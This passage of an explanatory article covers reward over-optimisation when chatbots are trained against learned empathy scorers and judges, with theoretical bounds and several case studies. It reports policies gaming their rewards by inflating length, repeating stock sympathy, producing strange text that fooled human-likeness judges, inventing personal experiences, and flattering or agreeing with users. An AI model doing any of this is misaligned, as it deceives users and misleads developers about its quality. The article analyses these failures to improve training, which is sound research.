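### What the ceiling means in practice

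Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data term is ln 201, or about 5.3 nats, and the gain is at most about 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, the data term is ln 2,001, or about 7.6 nats, and the limit on the gain rises by about a fifth, to about 3.9σ. Doubling the 3.3σ limit would take about 82 billion comparisons.

These numbers can't be used directly to set a divergence budget for a real chatbot, because nobody knows how to measure p for one. Only the product pM matters, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 has the same effect as collecting ten times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. In their model, a label gives no information about replies outside the comparison, but a real scorer learns general features, such as whether a reply gives a date, and applies them to replies that no labeller has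 seen.

The upper limit can also be far higher than the gain achievable with the available labels. To show that gains of roughly this order are achievable, Aouad's group consider comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) replies, which reveals the full ranking of those replies. With 100,000 comparisons, the set has 447 replies. If p is 0.01, only four or five of them are relevant to a typical message, and always choosing the best one gains about 1σ. The proven upper and lower limits come within a factor of √2 of each other only when both the data and the divergence budget are very large.

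A ceiling on the gain also doesn't imply a decline. In the construction that proves the lower limit, the proxy reward of a reply is its expected quality given the labels. Average proxy reward then equals average quality, so a larger divergence budget may bring no benefit but never lowers average quality. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget that grows faster than the data term risks over-optimisation, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. Quality falls only if the scorer makes systematic errors, such as overrating the sympathetic reply in the earlier three-reply example.

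In a related model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed proxy does worse than an untrained one. To prevent this, designers would have to put an impractical amount of information about what they want into the proxy, and one comparison label supplies at most one bit. The conditions describe a very capable system in a complex environment where most outcomes are nearly worthless. A chatbot that writes single replies close to its reference policy is a much milder case. The paper also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, which is roughly what developers hope to achieve by limiting divergence from the reference policy.

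### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 opening prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. About a third were about coding. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 600 replies to each prompt, and the gold model labelled 300 separate pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each scorer reached at any n.

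The table gives R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for four curves fitted to the peaks from ten scorers. Each curve has the form a + b·f(M), with a and b free to vary.

| Scorer and labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels (main fit) | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

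The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √ln M from ln M, because both curves are almost straight over this range. For the smallest scorer, a paired test found no significant difference between the two fits. With exact labels, √ln M fit significantly better for the two larger scorers. Under either curve, each tenfold increase in data brings a similar or slowly shrinking improvement. Because a and b were free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the constant in the theorem.

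The Bradley-Terry model generated the noisy labels, which sometimes ranked the worse reply higher when two replies were close in quality. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the exact ones. Two labellers this noisy would agree on at most about two thirds of the pairs, compared with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. With the noisy labels, ln M fitted very slightly better than √ln M for the smallest scorer. Aouad's group suspect that the predicted shape appears clearly only with enough labels for the noise to average out.

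The experiment also can't separate the effect of more labels on the improvement from the effect of a wider range of prompts. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A support team that collects 300 more comparisons about late refunds may gain less than one that collects them about a new kind of problem.

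The study used no human preferences and trained no policy, leaving both to future work. Besides best-of-n, it tested a method that reweights existing replies by e^(r/λ), which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty, and the fits were similar. But both methods choose among replies that the reference policy has already generated. Best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats from the reference policy, while the reinforcement learning runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* ended more than 100 nats away.

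### When there is too little data to learn from

Very small datasets may not produce a usable scorer. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size they tried were barely better than chance, and optimising against them hardly raised gold reward. Above that threshold, more data raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Larger scorers generally improved faster but did not need much less data to cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues say this last result contradicted some of their internal findings and may be peculiar to the experiment.

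Repeating the same data barely helped. A scorer that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The researchers also found weak evidence that two scorers with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

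### Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes

It also matters when developers collect the comparisons. As noted earlier, they can alternate between training the policy and refitting the scorer to comparisons of its newest replies. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

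$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d) + \beta d\ln k$$

The last term, βd ln k, is the benefit of collecting fresh data. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round reaches a peak gold reward of 0.90 at about 20 nats from the reference. Splitting the same distance into four rounds raises the reward to 2.14. The α term does not change, so fresh data would not remove the loss from ordinary random noise.

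The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances d add up from one round to the next. It also implies that quality grows without limit as the rounds become shorter. Gao's group acknowledge that this can't be true and that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

An early experiment with people supports the general idea. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with the same settings but different scorers. The first scorer learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. The second learned from the same number, but two thirds of them involved replies from improved models, including ones already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second scorer, although that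 scorer had learned from no more data. However, the study also gives reason to doubt that the coefficients stay constant. Its final scorer ranked 74% of pairs correctly on replies from the early models, but only 67% on replies from the models trained with reinforcement learning. Good replies are harder to tell apart, so a later round may start with a less reliable scorer.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as a simulated judge. The policy had 410 million parameters and the scorers had 70 million, and each round collected labels for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had diverged by about 200 nats. By the fourth, gold reward stayed positive even at large divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round,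 and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage came from quantity, since pooling gave the last scorer four times as much data as the first. But scorers trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round scorer with the same amount of data, so newer data helped too. These scorers were each trained on about 1,000 comparisons, which suggests the threshold of 2,000 is not universal. Averaging the scorers from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, although larger scorers of 160 million parameters benefited more from being combined.

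These results match the prediction only loosely. Wolf and colleagues did not fit the ln k formula to their data, and a slowdown after three rounds is roughly what a logarithm would produce anyway. The larger discrepancy is that the formula assumes each round continues training from the previous policy, which was the least successful approach in their experiments. Policies that had over-optimised in an early round rarely recovered, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable method was to return to the original policy each round and train it against the improved scorer.

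Updating more often can help further. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a much larger simulated judge. One version collected all its labels at the start, another retrained from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and others updated both the scorer and the policy after every 64 labels. All the versions that collected fresh labels beat the first. The best one also estimated the scorer's uncertainty and collected labels for the pairs where that uncertainty was highest. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the first version's result with 200,000.

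This does not contradict the bound on the gain, which assumes that developers choose the pairs without using earlier labels. When quality rises only with the logarithm of the data, a modest improvement in quality can equal a tenfold saving in labels. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Frequent updates can also make training collapse, as happened with earlier methods of this kind. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every reply.

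Companies already use repeated collection in deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots, with new reward models in each cycle. Seven of the eight models that Meta released publicly increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests. However, Meta changed the data, the scorers and the chatbot together, so these tests can't show how much the fresh comparisons contributed. A more engaging chatbot also isn't necessarily more empathetic.

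### How small empathy datasets are

Datasets for empathy are often small by these standards. The Sharma classifiers were trained on 10,143 labelled pairs of posts and responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling scorer that Sword Health, a digital health company, trained on about 30,000 samples based on the judgements of clinical psychologists. By contrast, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons for its general-purpose Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

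The table shows the bound for comparison datasets of these sizes, with each counselling sample counted as one comparison and p again set to 0.01 for illustration.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Data term (nats) | Ceiling on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling scorer | 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| Gao's synthetic labels | 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| Llama 2's starting data | 1,500,000 | 10.3 | 4.5σ |

Fifty times as much data raises the ceiling by only about a quarter, so a small dataset is less of a handicap than its size suggests. Counselling conversations may also be more alike than general prompts are, which would mean a larger p. If p were 0.1 for counselling, 30,000 comparisons would give a ceiling of 4.2σ, higher than 100,000 general comparisons would give.

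Counting labels can also overstate what a scorer has learned. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the total information labellers attend to, not simply the number of labels, limits reward learning. A tired labeller who skims a long conversation and prefers the warmer last sentence still adds one to M. Rare crisis conversations are a separate problem. If they are one in a thousand, a random sample of 30,000 comparisons will contain only about 30 of them.

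Adding targeted data did not fix the counselling scorer. Baldo and colleagues listed the habits that a policy had exploited, built about 15,000 pairs that favoured replies without them, and retrained the scorer with these pairs added. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new scorer, results on a separate counselling benchmark still rose and then fell while the score kept rising, and the policy's new bad habits were mostly different from the old ones. However, the researchers built the added pairs automatically rather than asking psychologists to judge them. They used the original scorer's marks to help choose the preferred replies, so any errors in those marks could pass into the new data. The experiment did not test whether new judgements from psychologists on the latest policy's replies would have worked better.

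## Training runs against learned empathy scorers

Researchers have trained chatbots with several empathy scorers, including Sword Health's counselling scorer. Most of these training runs had no gold reward model, so researchers could not track true quality during training. They usually discovered problems by reading the replies, and the exploits they found were simple, such as very long replies and stock sympathy.

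### A frozen classifier as the reward

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER, a model that makes TalkLife volunteers' replies more empathetic. It reads a distressed person's post and the volunteer's reply, then inserts or replaces sentences in the reply. In one example, a person fears they have lost their only two best friends, and the volunteer asks, "What happened between you two?" PARTNER adds "That's awful" before the question and "What caused you to break?" after it.

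The main reward was the change in the reply's score on the 0-to-6 empathy scale, as measured by the group's own frozen classifier, which was about 80% accurate. Sharma's group foresaw that a model might turn every reply into something like "That must have been really hard for you", so they added three other rewards. The fluency reward is higher for text that a general language model predicts easily. The coherence reward comes from a classifier that estimates whether a new sentence belongs with the sentences around it. The specificity reward is higher when the post and the rewritten reply predict each other well. "That must have been really hard for you" fits a bereavement, a lost job or a late refund, so it gives little help in guessing which one the person wrote about. The total reward was

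$$r = r_{\text{empathy}} + 10\,r_{\text{fluency}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{coherence}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{specificity}}$$

The researchers first deleted the empathetic sentences from replies and fine-tuned the model to put such sentences back. They then ran 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. In the table, distinct-2 measures diversity as the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches experts' rewrites.

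| Version | Change in empathy score | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| All four rewards | 1.64 | 0.381 | 0.139 |
| Without the coherence reward | 1.61 | 0.384 | 0.134 |
| Without the specificity reward | 1.61 | 0.386 | 0.130 |

The gain in empathy more than doubled, but the classifier that measured it had also supplied the reward. The increase therefore shows that training raised the classifier's score, but it is only weak evidence that real empathy improved. BLEU, which doesn't depend on the classifier, rose by only 9%, and diversity fell by 10%.

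Removing the coherence or specificity reward changed little. Human judges found the full version more empathetic than these reduced versions only about 55% of the time. The coherence reward could not have had much effect, because it adds at most 0.1 to the total, while one more point on the empathy scale adds 1. Without the specificity reward, diversity was slightly higher, so the policy did not converge on the generic reply even when no reward specifically discouraged it. Training may have ended before the policy found that reply, or the initial fine-tuning may have kept the policy away from it. The paper does not report a run with the empathy reward alone.

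The classifier would probably have rewarded the generic reply. Sharma's group also tested a style-transfer model with a distinct-2 of 0.0002, meaning it wrote almost the same words every time. In two of its three published examples, the whole reply is "I'm sorry to hear that." It still raised the empathy score by 0.97, more than PARTNER did before reinforcement learning. MIME, an older dialogue model, raised the score by 1.21 with a distinct-2 of 0.02, although it told the person worried about their two best friends, "That is a good thing to do." Human judges, however, found PARTNER's replies more specific than the style-transfer model's about 90% of the time.

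The judges were six graduate students in clinical psychology, who compared 50 to 100 examples for each model. They preferred PARTNER to every earlier model on empathy and specificity, but preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's about 80% to 90% of the time. PARTNER mostly won when the expert had left the original reply unchanged.

As the first section described, Wang and colleagues, who built PERM, later trained a stronger chatbot against similar classifiers and found no overall benefit. The chatbot's warmth score rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, while its score for demonstrated empathy fell from 12.6 to 12.4. These changes are small, but they are what one would expect from a reward for sympathetic wording.

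### Rewarding a match instead of a maximum

A developer can also train a chatbot towards a target level of empathy rather than the maximum. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a chatbot for matching the level of empathy in a human reply to the same message. They trained three classifiers on part of the Sharma data, one for each component of the scale. Each classifier estimates the probability that the chatbot's reply has the same level as the human reply, and the reward is the product of the three probabilities.

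Suppose the human reply asked a good question but expressed no emotion, and the chatbot's reply matches each level with a probability of 0.9. The reward is 0.9³, or 0.73. If the chatbot adds "I feel so sad for you" and the probability for emotional reactions drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. Stock sympathy therefore lowers the reward whenever the human reply contained none. The drawback is that training pushes the chatbot towards the level of empathy that people showed in the dataset, even when that level was wrong for the situation.

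Ma's group trained a 220-million-parameter model with PPO and a KL penalty of λ = 0.2. Diversity rose by about 15%, whereas it had fallen in PARTNER. The match with human empathy levels improved from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100, but the same classifiers supplied the reward and measured this result.

They also trained the model without the KL penalty. With the penalty, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better) was 12.9 after 1,600 steps. Without it, perplexity reached 14.5 after only 600 steps and kept rising. The empathy match was also slightly worse, at 68.9. The penalty therefore protected fluency in this run, but the researchers did not ask people to rate the unpenalised model.

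Three graduate students from the research team rated 100 replies from each of several finished models on a scale of 1 to 5. The new chatbot scored 3.73 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama model and 4.19 for ChatGPT. The students did not rate the version of the chatbot from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the empathy reward contributed to its score.

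### An accurate scorer that rewarded length

The scorers in both of those studies were small classifiers. Echo-N1, a companion chatbot that the company NatureSelect described in December 2025, used much larger ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a single number, on their empathy preference data, and trained a 32-billion-parameter generative judge for the same task. They tested both on held-out pairs like those in the training data and on pairs with replies from Kimi-K2, a different chatbot.

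| Scorer | Pairs like the training data | Pairs with Kimi-K2 replies |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| 32-billion-parameter generative judge | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The table somewhat exaggerates WorldPM's lead. The generative judges had to pick the better reply twice, with the order swapped, and be right both times. Independent random guesses would pass that test 25% of the time, while a scorer that ranked each pair at random would be right 50% of the time. Still, a developer choosing between the two trained scorers by accuracy would have picked WorldPM. Gemini did best on the unfamiliar replies, but it needed prompts thousands of tokens long, which made it too slow and expensive to use throughout training.

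When Zhang's group trained the chatbot against WorldPM with either GRPO or DAPO, its replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few steps. At first, the chatbot's output became more varied as it explored, and reward and length rose together. Then the variety shrank as the reward approached its maximum, because the chatbot had settled on long replies regardless of their content.

The researchers traced the problem to the preference data. They had kept only high-scoring answers as the preferred reply in each pair, and these were usually longer than the rejected ones. A manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better, but WorldPM had learned to give length too much weight.

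This also helps to explain how a scorer with 98% accuracy could fail so quickly. Held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs share their bias. If the better reply is longer in 90% of the pairs, a scorer that only counts words will be 90% accurate. Accuracy on the pairs in which the shorter reply is better would reveal the problem, but a random test set contains few of them. The Kimi-K2 replies were new to the scorer, but they didn't reveal the problem either, because Kimi-K2 had not been trained to exploit the scorer.

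### Reference replies and binary rewards

Zhang's group tried two changes to how they used WorldPM's scores. In the first, they compared each new reply with a fixed reference reply, taken from the preferred answers in the dataset. The reward was the estimated probability that the new reply was better. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples with the reference reply, compared with about 3,000 without it.

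Using the probability of beating the reference as the reward, instead of the raw score, limits the gain from extra length. If a long reply scores 3 points above the reference and an even longer one scores 6 points above it, the raw lead doubles, but the probability under the Bradley-Terry model rises only from 0.953 to 0.998. Writing a longer reply is still an easy way to beat the reference, which may be why the change only delayed the hacking.

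The second change was to make the reward binary, with 1 for a reply that beat the reference and 0 for one that didn't. This also delayed the hacking. The researchers suggest that a binary reward is closer to how people compare two replies and is harder to exploit. It may also have helped because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group. If every reply in a group beats the reference, their probabilities might range from 0.95 to 0.998, and GRPO would turn that small gap into a strong push towards the longest reply. With binary rewards, every reply in that group gets 1, so none is favoured.

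### The generative judge

The generative judge first writes a short profile of the user and their preferences, based on the conversation. It then assesses how well two replies show understanding of the user's experience, connect emotionally and offer support without pushing, and picks the better one. In one example, a student says that memorising material for an entrance exam is causing a breakdown. The first reply expresses sympathy and asks whether the student is still memorising. The second calls the task torture and offers to find instrumental music. The judge picks the second, on the grounds that the first reply's question sends the student back to the source of the distress.

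During training, the chatbot earned a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its reply to a reference written by Gemini. The researchers chose references that had scored 3 out of 5, and removed conversations in which the chatbot already beat the reference consistently. They saw this reward grow steadily, with no sudden jump in reply length.

That result supports the use of generative judges, but it doesn't show which feature made the difference. The judge reasons in text, compares replies with a reference and gives a binary reward, and WorldPM's results improved when it used the last two features. The stable run also included a second reward for sounding human, which may itself have discouraged very long replies. A rising reward curve isn't evidence of rising quality, as Gao's experiments showed.

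The judge itself was easy to over-optimise during its own training. Zhang's group trained it with reinforcement learning, multiplying a mark for its reasoning by a mark for its verdict. A correct verdict that covered half of the important reasoning would earn about 0.5, and a wrong verdict earned 0 however good the reasoning looked. When the group rewarded only correct verdicts, the training reward quickly levelled off near its maximum and accuracy on held-out pairs then declined. With the reasoning mark, accuracy kept improving. This test covered only the judge's training, so it doesn't show that rewarding reasoning would stop a chatbot from exploiting the finished judge.

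### A judge of human-likeness that passed its tests

Echo-N1's second reward came from a judge that classifies replies as written by a person or a machine. The researchers first tried general-purpose chatbots as the judge, and the policy learned to produce strange text that they misclassified as human. One such reply rejects "secular morality", tells the user "you are the hero in my heart" and ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with 95% confidence, citing the repetition and broken structure as signs of overflowing emotion.

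Zhang's group collected these outputs as a set of hard examples and trained two judges of their own. The first took only the reply as input. The second also took the conversation, and its training data included dialogues in which the last user message had been swapped for one from another conversation.

| Judge | Ordinary test | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
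| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The reply-only judge did better on both tests, and much better on the hard examples. But when the researchers used it as a reward, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that did not fit the logic of the conversation. For example, a customer asking for a refund might get a friendly remark about the weekend. The researchers found only the judge that was also given the conversation usable for reinforcement learning, even though it missed more than two thirds of the hard examples.

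The hard examples came from a policy that had exploited different judges, so they tested whether a new judge could detect old exploits. The reply-only judge could, but it had no way to detect a reply that didn't fit the conversation. Adding old exploits to a test set is still sensible, but the test can't predict how a policy will behave when trained against the new judge.

### Stock sympathy and repetition

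Chatbots tend to follow templates when expressing sympathy, even without an empathy reward. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) divided replies into moves, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing or giving advice, and looked for common sequences. In one of its two studies, a small set of patterns matched between 60% and 83% of replies from three language models, but only 6.4% of replies from people. Reinforcement learning against an empathy scorer therefore starts from a policy that is already repetitive, and can make it more so.

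*COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter emotional-support model's replies became increasingly repetitive late in training. Before replying, the model analysed the conversation, the user's emotions and the best support strategy. A generative scorer gave +1 or −1 to each of these three steps, to the reply compared with a reference, and to the format. The stated training objective had no KL penalty.

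To counter this, the researchers reduced the reward for replies that resembled others. For replies of ordinary length, their formula is roughly

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1+s_{\text{group}})(1+s_{\text{history}})}$$

Here s_group is a reply's average similarity to the other replies sampled for the same message, and s_history is its average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation. A reply that earns the full 5 points keeps 1.85 of them if s_group is 0.8 and s_history is 0.5, and 2.98 if they are 0.4 and 0.2. For very short messages such as "hello", the formula reduces the score by almost nothing.

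The next table shows results from two automated tests. The expression score rates the diversity of the replies, and the empathy score rates their emotional quality. The last column is the average final mood of a simulated user. All three are out of 100.

| Training | Expression | Empathy | User's final mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.0 | 75.5 | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 87.0 | 36.2 |
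| Reinforcement learning with reduced rewards for repetition | 76.9 | 88.2 | 48.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the empathy score by more than 11 points but lowered the expression score by about as much, a loss that a developer who looked only at empathy would have missed. The adjustment restored diversity without reducing empathy, and the simulated users' mood improved further. They abandoned 13 of 100 conversations in low spirits, down from 30.

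The formula favours repetitive replies when the five marks add up to a negative number, because dividing a negative reward makes it less negative. A poor reply that earns −3 ends up with −1.11 if it is repetitive (similarities of 0.8 and 0.5) but −1.79 if it is more original (0.4 and 0.2). The conversation history also includes the user's own messages, so a reply that reflects the user's words back, as counsellors often do, loses some reward.

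COMPEER's scorer was not very accurate. For each pair of replies, annotators chose whether the first was better, the second was better, the two were about equal, or neither was acceptable. The scorer matched their choice about 60% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Even the scorer's best version missed 64% of the wrong analyses of emotion and 55% of the wrong choices of strategy, and the policy received a point for each missed error.

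### Longer replies despite a length penalty

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) also found that length and repetition increased together. Their reward came from PsychoCounsel, a scorer trained on more than 36,000 preference pairs from counselling dialogues. They used GRPO with a KL penalty of λ = 0.01 and reduced the reward for replies longer than 200 tokens. They also trained a tagger to recognise ten supportive tactics, including validation, advice, questions and self-disclosure, and measured how often a tactic in one reply appeared again in the next.

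The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. A language model marked empathy from 1 to 5.

| Replies from | Words | Tactics per reply | Chance of repeating a tactic | Empathy mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 21 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Policy trained on the counselling scorer | 205 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
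| The same, with a reward for new tactics | 170 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| The same, with a reward for many tactics | 197 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

The counselling scorer alone almost tripled the length of the replies. The average reply had 205 words, which is usually more than 200 tokens, so the length penalty did not keep the average within its 200-token target. The KL penalty did not prevent the growth either.

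Much of the extra repetition may follow from the length of the replies. If tactics were chosen at random, a reply using 6.6 of the ten would repeat any given tactic from the previous reply 66% of the time, almost exactly the rate Zhan's group measured. The policy seems to have put most of the tactics into every reply instead of choosing the ones that suited the moment.

It is harder to say whether the longer replies were worse. The empathy mark rose a lot, and the replies did much more to encourage users to elaborate on their problem. But the same judge gave the short human replies the lowest mark in the table, so its marks may rise with length, as the scorer's do. Its marks agreed moderately well with those of human experts when averaged over whole conversations (a weighted kappa of 0.58), but the researchers checked this agreement on human replies of about 21 words, not on replies of 200.

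There is some evidence that users dislike repetition. In 69 conversations, the more a chatbot repeated its tactics, the less willing users were to use it again (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). The researchers tested eight correlations and only this one was significant, so it could be due to chance.

Rewarding the policy for using different tactics from those in its previous reply reduced repetition to 0.42 and kept the empathy score high. But when it was rewarded for using many tactics within one reply, it used almost nine of the ten every time, and its score for talking about itself, where lower is better, rose from 1.08 before training to 4.23. One of the ten tactics is self-disclosure, such as "I've had that happen to me before too," so a chatbot can earn this reward by inventing experiences.

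### Human ratings and repeated runs

None of these studies plotted human ratings of empathy against KL divergence. Ma's group came closest to testing the penalty, but they measured fluency and the match with human empathy levels, at one penalty strength and at zero. Baldo's counselling run showed over-optimisation on a benchmark, but people did not rate the replies during training. In the other runs, the policy exploited the scorer or became more repetitive, but the evidence can't show at what divergence a user would have started to find the replies worse.

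The developers of each system also ran most of the evaluations, often with judges related to the training signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to create Echo-N1's preference data, wrote its reference replies and then served as the main judge of the finished chatbot. By Gemini's marks, Echo-N1 succeeded with 14 of 30 simulated users and the original model with none. On the company's own test of memory, consistency and common sense, however, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 45.5 to 29.1, and reinforcement learning brought it back up only to 34.5. An empathy score would not detect that a support chatbot had forgotten what the customer said ten messages earlier.

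Few of the studies repeated their training runs. Ma's group used five random seeds and found little variation, but the others mostly report one result per setting. The difference in results between 3,000 and 4,000 samples in the Echo-N1 comparison, for instance, could be partly due to chance.

Independent repetitions are also rare. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reran PERM's training with the published code and data but a different judge. The chatbot's score on CounselBench, a test of counselling replies, rose from 3.59 to 3.92, and its results on programming and medical questions improved modestly. Training did not correct the chatbot's sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A customer who insists that a 14-day refund period is 40 days could therefore get a kinder reply that still agrees with the mistake.

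## Training runs with simulated users or written criteria as the judge

Scoring one reply at a time doesn't measure whether the customer ends the conversation better off. Developers can have a language model play the person seeking support and use the feelings it reports as the reward, rather than real users' approval. Other developers continue to score single replies, but with a language model that follows detailed written criteria, much like the generative judge that Zhang and colleagues built for Echo-N1. Both methods replace the small classifier with a language model's judgement, which a chatbot can also learn to exploit.

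### A simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot at Tencent on conversations with simulated users. A language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) plays a person with a personality, a recent problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator writes out reasoning about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

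Suppose a simulated customer with a late refund starts with a score of 50, drops to 35 when the chatbot recites the refund policy, and rises to 80 when it finds the missing payment. The final score gives a reward of 0.8. A chatbot that expressed warm sympathy but never found the payment would earn the same reward if the customer also ended at 80.

The 500 training scenarios use eight hidden intentions, a variety meant to stop the chatbot from exploiting one kind of user. In 58 scenarios the person wants useful advice, and in 66 they want a critical analysis of what went wrong. In about a quarter of the scenarios, the person wants agreement that they are not at fault (66) or sincere praise for what they did (57). A chatbot could do well in these by, for example, telling a customer who missed a 14-day deadline by three weeks that the shop was to blame.

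The researchers trained the chatbot with two algorithms, and with or without a reasoning step before each reply. They tested it on everyday chat and on 100 new scenarios from SAGE's Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same emotion score. A conversation fails if the emotion score ends below 10.

| Version | Sentient Benchmark | Failed conversations | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
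| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. It lost little elsewhere, with its mathematics score falling from 77.8 to 76.6. It gained 66 points on the emotional scenarios it had trained for but only 24 in everyday chat, where it stayed well behind Gemini's score of 83.3.

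Versions trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". The empathy classifiers also rewarded these stock phrases, and giving the simulated user a detailed biography did not prevent them. Reasoning helped, perhaps because it made the chatbot work out what the particular user wanted before it answered.

Wang's group argue that the chatbot didn't simply learn to write more, because the best version's replies grew longer only after its emotion scores had risen. This is fair evidence against length as the main exploit, but length isn't the only possible exploit. Praise became much more common during training, and so did tactics the researchers call deep empathy. These include agreeing with the user through self-disclosure and telling a personal story, which a chatbot would have to invent. Advice remained rare throughout.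 The researchers treat it as a low-effort shortcut that the reward discourages, but a customer who can't pay the rent may need advice more than praise.

### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable and present it as a way around the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can compare an answer with one known to be correct. DeepSeek-V3 scores the refund customer's mood and gives a written reason for the score. A developer can judge whether the reason is plausible, but there is no known correct score to compare it with.

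They also describe the score as deterministic, meaning the same conversation should always get the same score. Every frozen reward model that outputs a number has this property, including the one that rewarded Echo-N1 for length. A consistent error is, if anything, easier to exploit than a random one, because exploiting it raises the score every time. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from data how people react, so the emotion score is still a learned reward.

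If scores are rising because simulated customers reward flattery, a developer can find that out from the written reasons but not from the scores alone. The score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in single messages. However, those correlations come from earlier work that used the simulator only to evaluate chatbots, so they may not hold once developers train a chatbot to raise the score.

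### One simulator for training and testing

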